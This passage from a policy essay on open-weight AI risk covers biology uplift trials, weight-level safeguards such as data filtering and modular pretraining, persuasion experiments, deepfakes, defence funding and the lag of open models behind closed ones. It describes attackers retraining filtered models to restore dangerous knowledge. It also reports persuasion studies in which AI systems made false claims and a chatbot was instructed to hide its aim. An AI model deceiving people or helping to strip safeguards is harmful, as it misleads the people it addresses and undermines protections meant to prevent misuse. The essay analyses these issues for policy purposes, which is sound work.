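The design could overstate or understate what a real group could do. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately, so finishing them was easier than completing a real project. But they worked alone for eight weeks with four hours of training in using the models, and a determined group might take a year and learn to ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer biology tools make fewer of the mistakes that held their participants back.

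Written tests had suggested that AI models would help much more. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy proposal on open weights and biological risk, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory protocols. It also reports that in Anthropic's trials on acquiring biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards. Hong's participants had access to both models. Knowing an answer or writing a better plan evidently does not carry over fully to laboratory work.

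Developers have nonetheless set their thresholds cautiously. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes several decisions from that year. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. Google DeepMind warned that a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its critical level within months. These statements concern risks the companies could not rule out, so they don't contradict the trial.

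The trial also provides no direct evidence about 2026 models. Monrad and colleagues cite tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to argue that AI agents now require changes to DNA screening. If an agent can check its own sequences and correct a beginner's mistakes, it removes the obstacle that remained with the 2025 models. Poor manual skill would still be an obstacle until automated laboratories did the handling, and Monrad and colleagues already list those laboratories among the next things to secure.

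### Safeguards built into the weights

Besides investing in defence or withholding the weights, a developer could publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. If this worked, it would preserve many of the benefits of open release while reducing the danger.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several models from scratch. A keyword filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In one version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

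The filtered models scored poorly on a test of knowledge related to biological threats but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on relevant text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had added safeguards after the initial training. Earlier methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

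That is a large improvement, but the starting point was low. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, which ran on 550 billion tokens, and someone with modest funds could pay for it. Any such barrier also weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every year, a safeguard that costs $8,000 to remove today will cost $1,000 to remove in three years.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, for instance through a search tool, and making the model more resistant to training would not fix this. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safeguard applied after training helped, but no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied information.

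The results may not carry over to the largest models. The test models had 6.9 billion parameters, while the largest current models have trillions, and the unfiltered version scored only about 50% on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. A larger model may need fewer examples to relearn a subject, or may use the biology it still knows to work out some of what was removed. The failed attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss is also discouraging.

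Filtering also discards useful biology, because a filter strict enough to exclude dangerous papers removes papers that vaccine researchers need. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a December 2025 paper whose contributors include researchers at Anthropic, tries to avoid this trade-off. Its method reserves some of the network's weights for a chosen subject and, during training, steers what the model learns about that subject into those weights. The developer then sets them to zero, which removes the subject and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge mostly intact.

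*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, extends this to several subjects at once. Its method attaches a separate module for each subject, so a single training run yields many versions of a model. Training a separate filtered model for each group of users would be far too expensive at the frontier. With this method, which is the "modular training" that Amodei called promising, a developer could publish the version without the virology module and give the complete one to vetted vaccine laboratories. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents a related design in which the removable parts are some of the specialised "experts" that many large models already contain.

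The modular approach makes filtering cheaper and less wasteful, but it is designed to approximate a filtered model, so the same doubts probably apply. An attacker could still train the published version on the missing subject or give it the relevant documents. The complete version also becomes a target for theft, and if its weights leaked, the public version's safeguards would no longer matter.

Even a lasting safeguard would protect only the models that have it. Existing open models keep whatever they learned, and a rival developer can publish an unfiltered model of similar ability the following month. Moonshot AI voluntarily left offensive cyber skills out of Kimi 3.1. A government could instead make filtered or modular training a condition of publishing the most capable models. That would restrict release, but much less than keeping the weights private.

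## Societal resilience and who would pay for it

Societal resilience is the capacity of institutions and ordinary people to prevent, withstand and recover from harm caused by widely available AI. DNA screening and software patches each deal with one kind of attack, but no single fix covers harms such as fraud and political manipulation, which involve banks, online platforms, courts and the public.

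### Adapting to models people already have

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a model to its damage into five steps. A government can intervene in the first two by changing what developers build or who can get it. Adaptation means intervening in the last three to reduce the damage from models that people already have. The paper's running example is an email that tricks an employee into giving away company secrets. The table applies these steps to a simpler fraud, in which a criminal poses as a builder and asks the builder's customers to pay into a new account.

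| Step | In the fraud | Ways to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing messages | Change what the model can do |
| Diffusion | The company publishes the weights | Release restriction |
| Use | The criminal has the model write to the builder's customers | Avoidance: keep customer lists private, make it harder to open bank accounts under false names, prosecute fraudsters |
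| Initial harm | A customer sends the money | Defence: check that the account name matches the builder's, hold large first payments for a day |
| Impact | The customer cannot afford to pay the real builder | Remedy: freeze the criminal's account, reimburse the customer |

Prosecution counts as avoidance, although it happens after the crime, because the threat of it puts other criminals off.

The effects of the three kinds of adaptation multiply. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim £10,000, for a total loss of £500,000. If avoidance cuts attempts to 700, defence cuts the success rate to 2%, and remedies recover half the money, the loss falls by 86% to £70,000, although no single measure would have cut it by more than 60%. But if a new model then lets criminals make ten times as many attempts, the loss rises to £700,000 even with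 all three measures in place, which is more than before anyone adapted.

Adaptation therefore has to be repeated, and Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a cycle. In the fraud example, banks and police first work out how criminals are using the new model and how much damage to expect. They then compare possible responses, including how each would affect honest customers, since holding payments for a day would also delay house purchases. Finally, they put the best responses in place, measure whether fraud falls, and start again. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. The cycle can fail at any stage. The banks may not share what they know, the police may lack trained staff, or the criminal's account may be in a country that won't cooperate.

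Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as training gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. Governments cannot supervise every small group that could afford to train a capable model. Adaptation also makes it easier to keep the benefits of open weights. But they call adaptation a "crucial complement" to controls on models, and they want companies to release their most advanced systems in stages so that society has more time to adapt. Their framework supports spending on defences, but not the claim that this spending could replace restrictions on open-weight models.

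### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to claiming that defensive investment can substitute for restrictions. They argue that governments should make society more resilient and reject "nonproliferation", meaning limits on how many people can get powerful AI. They count licensing, bans on open weights, and even techniques that make a model forget dangerous knowledge as nonproliferation.

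One of their reasons is that a model rarely has enough information to detect misuse. A request for a friendly message about a change of bank details could come from a builder or a fraudster. The people best placed to tell them apart work downstream, at the email provider or the bank. This argument works well for fraud, where each request looks innocent by itself. It is weaker for a request to write a working exploit for a hospital's software, which is suspicious whoever sends it.

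Advocates of defensive investment also doubt that anyone could enforce nonproliferation. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, criminals ignore licences, and as models became cheaper to build, governments would have to monitor more and more people. A society that relied on keeping models scarce would be badly exposed when one leaked. If everyone used the same few models, a flaw in one would affect every product built on it.

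Narayanan and Kapoor's last reason is political. A licensing rule limits people's freedom because of a danger that many reasonable people do not believe in, whereas a budget for defences does not limit freedom. They therefore prefer policies that would help whichever view of AI is right, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection. They put open model releases in a separate group of policies, which would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies "cautiously" and being ready to change course. Their support for open weights thus depends on a forecast about AI as well as on the quality of defences.

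The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, disputes that forecast in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, and thinks AI will spread as fast as its most eager users adopt it. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, rejects the premise but says the policy conclusions are probably right anyway, because slowing a country's own defences is most dangerous when it faces abnormally powerful AI.

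Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy slowly because organisations take years to change how they work. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that an attacker can skip this process. Hospitals cannot skip it, so the slow adoption that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs is also a reason to worry about whether defences will be ready in time.

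In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. They still oppose this, but concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. They estimate that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, because open models follow closely behind closed ones. They want governments to spend those months on defences for schools, hospitals and power grids. This is closer to saying that defences reduce the need for restrictions than that they replace them.

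### Persuasion

Political persuasion is hard to build resilience against because there is nothing to patch or filter out. The target reads an argument and changes their mind, as people do in any healthy democracy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI moved it.

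| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The claims did not need to be true, since participants who heard a higher share of false ones were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

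Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The conversations were also with paid participants and lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from strangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They repeated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). The experiments do not quite test this prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's interests. In a further experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity, and the AI raised over three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers did. This is a closer test, but most people would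 not regard giving pennies to charity as being tricked into harming themselves.

One defence is to tell people that they are talking to a machine, as the EU has required since August 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this on 1,500 British adults and found that a label made no real difference. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Almost everyone had realised it was a chatbot anyway. The shift fell to 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim. But this second defence depends on the campaign disclosing its own instructions, which a covert campaign running an open model on its own machines would not do.

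A general warning avoids this problem because the persuader does not have to cooperate. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can follow instructions to persuade and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments, which have not yet been peer reviewed, the warning reduced the change in opinion by about 46%, with a plausible range of 33% to 58%. A reduction of that size in Hackenburg's results would make the AI about as persuasive as the professional canvassers.

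But participants saw the warning just before the conversation. Someone messaged by a stranger will see a warning only if the app shows one, and a public information campaign may have little effect a few months later. Warnings also seem to work less well outside politics. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who read detailed warnings about a flattering chatbot thought differently of it but were just as likely to accept its advice, perhaps because flattery works on feelings that a warning does not change. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that labels modelled on online shopping rules did not adequately protect consumers from a chatbot promoting sponsored products.

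The best available defence against political persuasion therefore stops perhaps half of the effect, under favourable conditions. This does not make a strong case for restricting open weights. All six AI models in Hackenburg's comparisons of opinion change were closed, so those results do not show what publishing weights adds. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if a few companies controlled the most persuasive models, they could decide which positions the models argued for. Open weights would weaken that control, although they would also remove the companies' ability to ban accounts that spread lies.

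### Sexual images made without consent

Bernardi and colleagues list fake sexual images of real people among the harms that open weights have already caused. For example, a man could use an open image model at home to make a sexual picture of a coworker and post it in a group chat. She might learn of it only after everyone she works with has seen it.

Adaptation can help somewhat at each stage. Websites can remove models that users have adapted to depict a particular person, and the threat of prosecution may deter people whom the police could identify. Platforms can block copies of images they already know about, but this does not catch new images. Once a new image has been posted, only remedies are left. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a request from the person depicted. This limits how far the image spreads, but it does not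 delete copies already saved on colleagues' phones. The harm also cannot be reversed the way a bank can refund a fraud victim, because nobody can make people forget an image they have seen.

In the two-factor model, *d* is low here because most of the harm happens before any general defence acts. The substitution claim fails because it requires good defences. But *r*, the share of the loss that a restriction prevents, is also low for most new models, because existing ones run on ordinary laptops and phones. A restriction would be more useful for a model that could do something existing open models cannot, such as make convincing video from a single photograph. A government could require the developer to remove that ability before publishing, much as some developers filter out dangerous biology.

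The better immediate response is to punish the people who make and share deepfake images. A review in the online legal journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against restricting models does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor would also rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it.

### Why markets supply too little defence

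Companies have good reason to buy some defences, such as offline backups, because the buyer gets most of the benefit. Other defences are public goods, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. Suppose securing a free piece of software would cost $1 million and save each of 1,000 companies $5,000. The work would be worth $5 million in total, but no company would spend $1 million to save $5,000. They could split the bill at $1,000 each, but any one of them would do better to let the other 999 pay.

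Monitoring sewage for new pathogens and developing vaccines for diseases that may never appear have the same problem. Buterin, quoted by Big Think, argues that the decentralised defences he favours face a further difficulty because removing central points of control interferes with many ordinary business models. He therefore considers public-goods funding essential to d/acc.

Governments can sometimes make a defence profitable by changing who bears the loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to a cap. Preventing fraud now saves banks money, so they have a reason to pay for better checks. This works because fraud losses are frequent and small enough for a bank to absorb. No company could reimburse the victims of a pandemic, and Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable has the same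 limitation.

The rest of the money has to come from taxes. In their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. They explain that resilience needs many bodies to act together. Congress has to pass laws and provide the money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and councils have to use what they get. A restriction needs only an order from the president, and its most visible burden falls on a few companies.

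The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that concentrating on restrictions may draw money and political attention away from cyber defence. That is plausible, but dropping restrictions would not automatically lead to more spending on defences. The industry's open letter of July 2026, for example, contained no request for a defence budget.

### The commitment problem

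Even a government that sincerely chooses defences over restrictions may not keep funding the defences. Nobody can reverse the decision not to restrict a model once the developer has published it, but defences need money every year, and a later government can cut it. In 2004 the US Congress set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, a programme to buy medicines and vaccines against biological and other attacks. Although this was an unusually firm commitment, Congress later moved part of the money to other purposes. In 2025 the US government also began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects.

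The two-factor model can show how much this matters. Suppose that defences will prevent 90% of a potential loss of 100 if their budget survives, but only 50% if a later government cuts it. A restriction that costs 10 would prevent 30% of the remaining loss, which is 3 if the budget survives and 15 if it is cut. If the budget survives with probability *s*, the restriction saves 15 − 12*s* on average, which exceeds its cost when *s* is below about 42%. A government that puts the probability below that level should therefore restrict the model, even though the restriction would be unnecessary if full funding were certain.

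This calculation is slightly generous to publishing, because a government could later lift the restriction but could not undo the release.

Political support for defences may also weaken after a model's weights are published. Developers who want to publish have a reason to lobby for defences while a restriction is still possible, but they lose that reason once the weights are out. Successful defences attract little support because voters do not notice attacks that fail.

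Budget cuts do less harm to durable defences than to those that need constant spending. An air filter keeps working for a while after its grant ends, and a software flaw that has been fixed doesn't need fixing again, but disease monitoring stops when the staff leave. A government that doubts its successors will keep up the funding should buy more durable defences, although it still needs ongoing work such as disease monitoring.

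### Tying openness to funding

A government could link the release of open-weight models to defensive spending by funding the defences first. Bernardi and colleagues come close to this, recommending both money for adaptation and staged releases that give society time to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest now, and warn that those that don't may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. But neither proposal makes release conditional on the funding. A government without the power to delay publication could fund defences early and still have a developer publish a model before those defences are ready.

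A levy on AI companies could fund defences without depending on the annual budget, though a legislature could still repeal it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and a levy for defence could work in the same way. Such a levy would be hard to collect from the developers of open-weight models, who may earn nothing when someone downloads a model, and a foreign developer could ignore it. A tax on hosted AI services, whether the model is open or closed, would raise money more reliably, but companies that keep control of their models would then pay for risks created partly by companies that do not.

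The firmest link would be to permit a release only once defences reach a stated level. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, a tiered system for judging whether a model is safe to publish "under current conditions" and, if not, what further safeguards it needs. Tse and colleagues likewise compare a model's danger with what society can absorb. Neither group sets a numerical level for the defences. A government could do so by requiring, for example, that 90% of DNA suppliers pass a screening test before anyone publishes a model above a certain level of biological ability.

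Such a rule would give open-weight developers a strong reason to lobby for DNA screening, and perhaps to pay for it. But it would also restrict releases, so advocates of the substitution claim would have to give up part of that claim to accept it. It could also be unfair to developers, who would have to wait if a government neglected its share of the work.

Requiring the 90% standard to be met again at each release would help solve the commitment problem. Developers publish new models every few months, so a cut to the screening budget would delay the next model, and the companies waiting to publish it would have a reason to defend the budget. If the milestone applied only once, the government could cut the budget the day after the release.

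## Restrictions that buy time for defences

A restriction can gain time for a defence. For example, a rule could delay a model's release until DNA suppliers pass a screening test. People who favour this approach think restrictions and defences are each more valuable when the other is present. If nobody uses the delay to improve the defences, it mostly postpones the harm.

### Adaptation buffers

Like Bernardi and colleagues, Helen Toner starts from the falling cost of matching what earlier models could do in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years. The best models still cost more each year, so a government can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres. But to stop a fixed ability from spreading, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, it has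 to watch more people every year.

Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that controlling real nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

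Toner concludes that indefinite restrictions would be invasive and would fail anyway. But she criticises open-source advocates who end their argument there, because the danger remains. She proposes building defences, many of which involve no AI, in the period between a capability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available. This "adaptation buffer", as she calls it, resembles NTIA's policymaking runway except in its purpose.

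There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers or governments can delay the open equivalents of frontier models, so that the buffer ends later. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that it starts sooner, which restricts nobody. If a forecast comes three months before a closed model has the capability, and open models gain it four months after the closed model does, defenders have seven months.

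Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The US has been slow to use that time, since its DNA screening policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

She accepts that a buffer may be too short, and that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Something close to this happened in August 2026. According to Zhipu's description of *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, published two months earlier, and all its gains come from further training. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws, and its cyber ability grew faster than Zhipu expected. Another group with similar methods and enough computing power might have achieved much of this using GLM-5.2's published weights.

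### How far open models lag

The length of the buffer depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. It measured the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day of the period, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They considered the closed model not clearly ahead if the open one beat it in at least 5% of these recalculations.

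That test is lenient. The average lag would be six months if the open model's main estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI adds that its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers tune them to public ones. Companies also sometimes withhold their most capable closed models, which then have too few public scores to enter the index.

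*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag for cyberattacks alone. It covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

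AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at cyberattacks, so its lag on this test was longer than AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

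In 2025 AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. The comparison also predates any attempt by open-model developers to match the large jump in ability that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026.

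Other measurements give similar figures. CAISI (2026), the US testing centre, compared GLM-5.2's general ability with that of closed models from December 2025, and its cyber ability with that of closed models from February 2026. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a cyber estimate from October.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
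|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Open models generally | 5.7 months |
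| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the American developer's report in September that Zhipu's newest model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Both findings could be right, because a model can be strong at one task and weaker across a broad set of tasks.

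The cyber figures do not apply to biology, where defences take longest to build. They also measure ability without accounting for price. A full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, the weaker model, for the price of one with a closed model.

### Which defences fit into four months

Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous capability and defenders begin work at once. A cloud company needs one month to secure its servers, and a country's hospitals need two years to replace their old equipment. The table shows how long each stays exposed after attackers can download an equally capable open model. The one-month and two-year figures are invented.

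| When the open model appears | Cloud company exposed for | Hospitals exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 1 month | 24 months |
| After 4 months | 0 | 20 months |
| After 6 months | 0 | 18 months |
| After 16 months | 0 | 8 months |

The four-month lag removes all of the cloud company's exposure but only a sixth of the hospitals'. A restriction that adds two months to the lag does nothing more for the company, but it cuts the hospitals' remaining exposure from 20 months to 18.

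Extra delay helps a defence that is quick to build if the work starts late. If the cloud company heard of the danger only after three and a half months, it would finish its defence two weeks after the open model appeared, and a two-week restriction would protect it completely.

The table somewhat understates the benefit of delay, because it counts every hospital as exposed until the last one finishes. If hospitals replace equipment at a steady pace, most are still vulnerable in the early months, which are the months a delay covers. The four-month lag then cuts the total time hospitals spend exposed by about 31%, since 1 − (20/24)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.31. A short delay therefore helps a defence that takes two years to deploy, but most of the exposure remains.

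Ordinary software repairs can take slightly longer than four months. Anthropic describes an industry convention of publishing a new flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. Suppose a new closed model finds a flaw on its first day, the maintainers take all 90 days to fix it, and an organisation installs the fix in 43 days, the median Verizon reports. The organisation is then protected against the flaw on day 133, about 11 days after a four-month lag ends.

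Attackers may not have to wait for the flaw's publication either. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Browsers that update themselves are among the easiest targets to defend, so other targets may be at greater risk.

### Project Glasswing

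Defender-first access gives defenders a capable model before others can obtain it. A company can do this with a closed model without any new law. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the best-documented example, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 50 organisations had access at first. By June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

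Anthropic has not announced an end to Glasswing members' privileged access. On 6 October, six months after the launch, it opened a larger programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to models that block fewer cyber requests. Glasswing's members moved into one of these levels. OpenAI also has a staged-access programme, called Daybreak.

Anthropic also searched open-source software and reported what it found to the maintainers. The table compares its public dashboard from May, as copied by Openwall (2026), with the version Anthropic (2026) published in November.

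| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched just over three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about and maintainers have had little time to deal with the latest reports.

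Anthropic's May update, as quoted on longform.social, explains part of the delay. Several maintainers had too few people to keep up, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. Maintainers were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people.

Not every finding is a real or serious flaw. The security company VulnCheck points out that Claude rated the severity of its own discoveries, and describes a handful of findings that included three false positives, an ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about the low number of patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's dashboard now gives details of findings whose disclosure period has ended, so outsiders can check some of them.

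Glasswing's head start let defenders find flaws much faster than they could repair them. Even allowing for large errors, this suggests that access to a better model was not the main obstacle for open-source projects. By November, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to search the same public code, and it can probably find some of the unpatched flaws. Paying maintainers to write and check patches might have protected more software than giving the model to another hundred organisations.

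### Who gets the head start

All the launch partners Anthropic named are American, and all except the Linux Foundation are large companies. Starting with them makes sense because when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software benefits, including people who never had access to the model.

Software that only one organisation uses gets no such benefit. A water company with its own control system has to search that system itself or hire somebody who can. Organisations like this are also the least likely to know about a programme or meet its entry requirements.

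Selective access can also distort competition. A small security firm has trouble competing with CrowdStrike if only CrowdStrike can use the best model for finding flaws. Anthropic's new tiers reduce this problem by letting more people apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies, which is the choice between users that Buterin objects to. If a public body set the criteria and heard appeals, the decisions would be more accountable, but perhaps too slow for a four-month buffer.

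Zhipu tried defender-first access with an open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Zhipu would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Everyone was due to get the weights after the two weeks, so any unfair advantage for the partners would be brief. But two weeks is less than half the median time an organisation takes to install a fix.

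### When other countries publish

The buffer ends when the first sufficiently capable open model appears anywhere. If a US rule held back American developers for 12 months and a Chinese developer published such a model after four, defenders would have four months. The open models that AISI and CAISI tested were Chinese, so a rule that bound only American developers would probably have gained little time in 2026.

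Companies already face this problem with voluntary restraint. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Anthropic, which warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons, with DeepSeek, whose open model R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. These benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but DeepSeek could release its model regardless of what Anthropic decided.

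Governments might lengthen the lag indirectly, through export controls on chips. Toner thinks these controls are useless for stopping someone from running a model on eight processors in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build the clusters that train frontier models. If a developer needs such a cluster to catch up with the frontier, controls could delay its next open model. But they would delay harmless models too, so they are a poorly targeted way to protect hospitals.

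An agreement with China would be more direct. Brookings has published essays on whether the United States and China could cooperate against AI misuse by non-state groups, written by American and Chinese participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue. The two countries have some common interest, since a criminal with a downloaded model can rob a Chinese bank as easily as an American one. But China's draft export controls would give open-source releases automatic licences, so in their present form they are unlikely to delay publication much.

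Even an incomplete agreement could help. If China and the US both accepted a 12-month delay and a developer in a third country published after seven months, the buffer would grow from four months to seven. Each further extension would require another country to join, and any country that stayed out could attract developers who wanted to publish.

### Whether delay is worth having

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that it is too late to keep powerful hacking tools from attackers. He wrote after the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and larger attacks. In his view, the agencies no longer think that anyone can restrict such tools to well-meaning users.

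This argues strongly against permanent restrictions but less strongly against short ones. AISI's tests a month later still found a lag of at least four months, which AISI values as "preparation time" for defenders. The agencies' advice to prepare also makes more sense if some time remains.

Another objection is that delaying open models hurts the defenders who rely on them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who says the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

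Both sides can be right about different defenders. Hugging Face had the staff to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers and act on the results, but few hospitals do. How much a delay hurts defenders also depends on which models are already available, just as marginal risk does. A two-month delay to GLM-5.3 would have left Hugging Face with GLM-5.2, which it had already used successfully. Someone who argues that a new open model adds little for attackers, because they can use the previous one, should expect it to add little for defenders too.

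Supporters of adaptation buffers don't consider it an objection that restrictions "only delay". Toner reports that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want modest measures such as delaying open releases of new capabilities by a year or two. Her own view is similar, and she blames some of the bitterness of the debate on their failure to make clear how modest their proposals are. In the two-factor model, a delay is most useful if it raises *d*. Glasswing's backlog suggests that time and access alone may not raise it much.

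### What starts a restriction and what ends it

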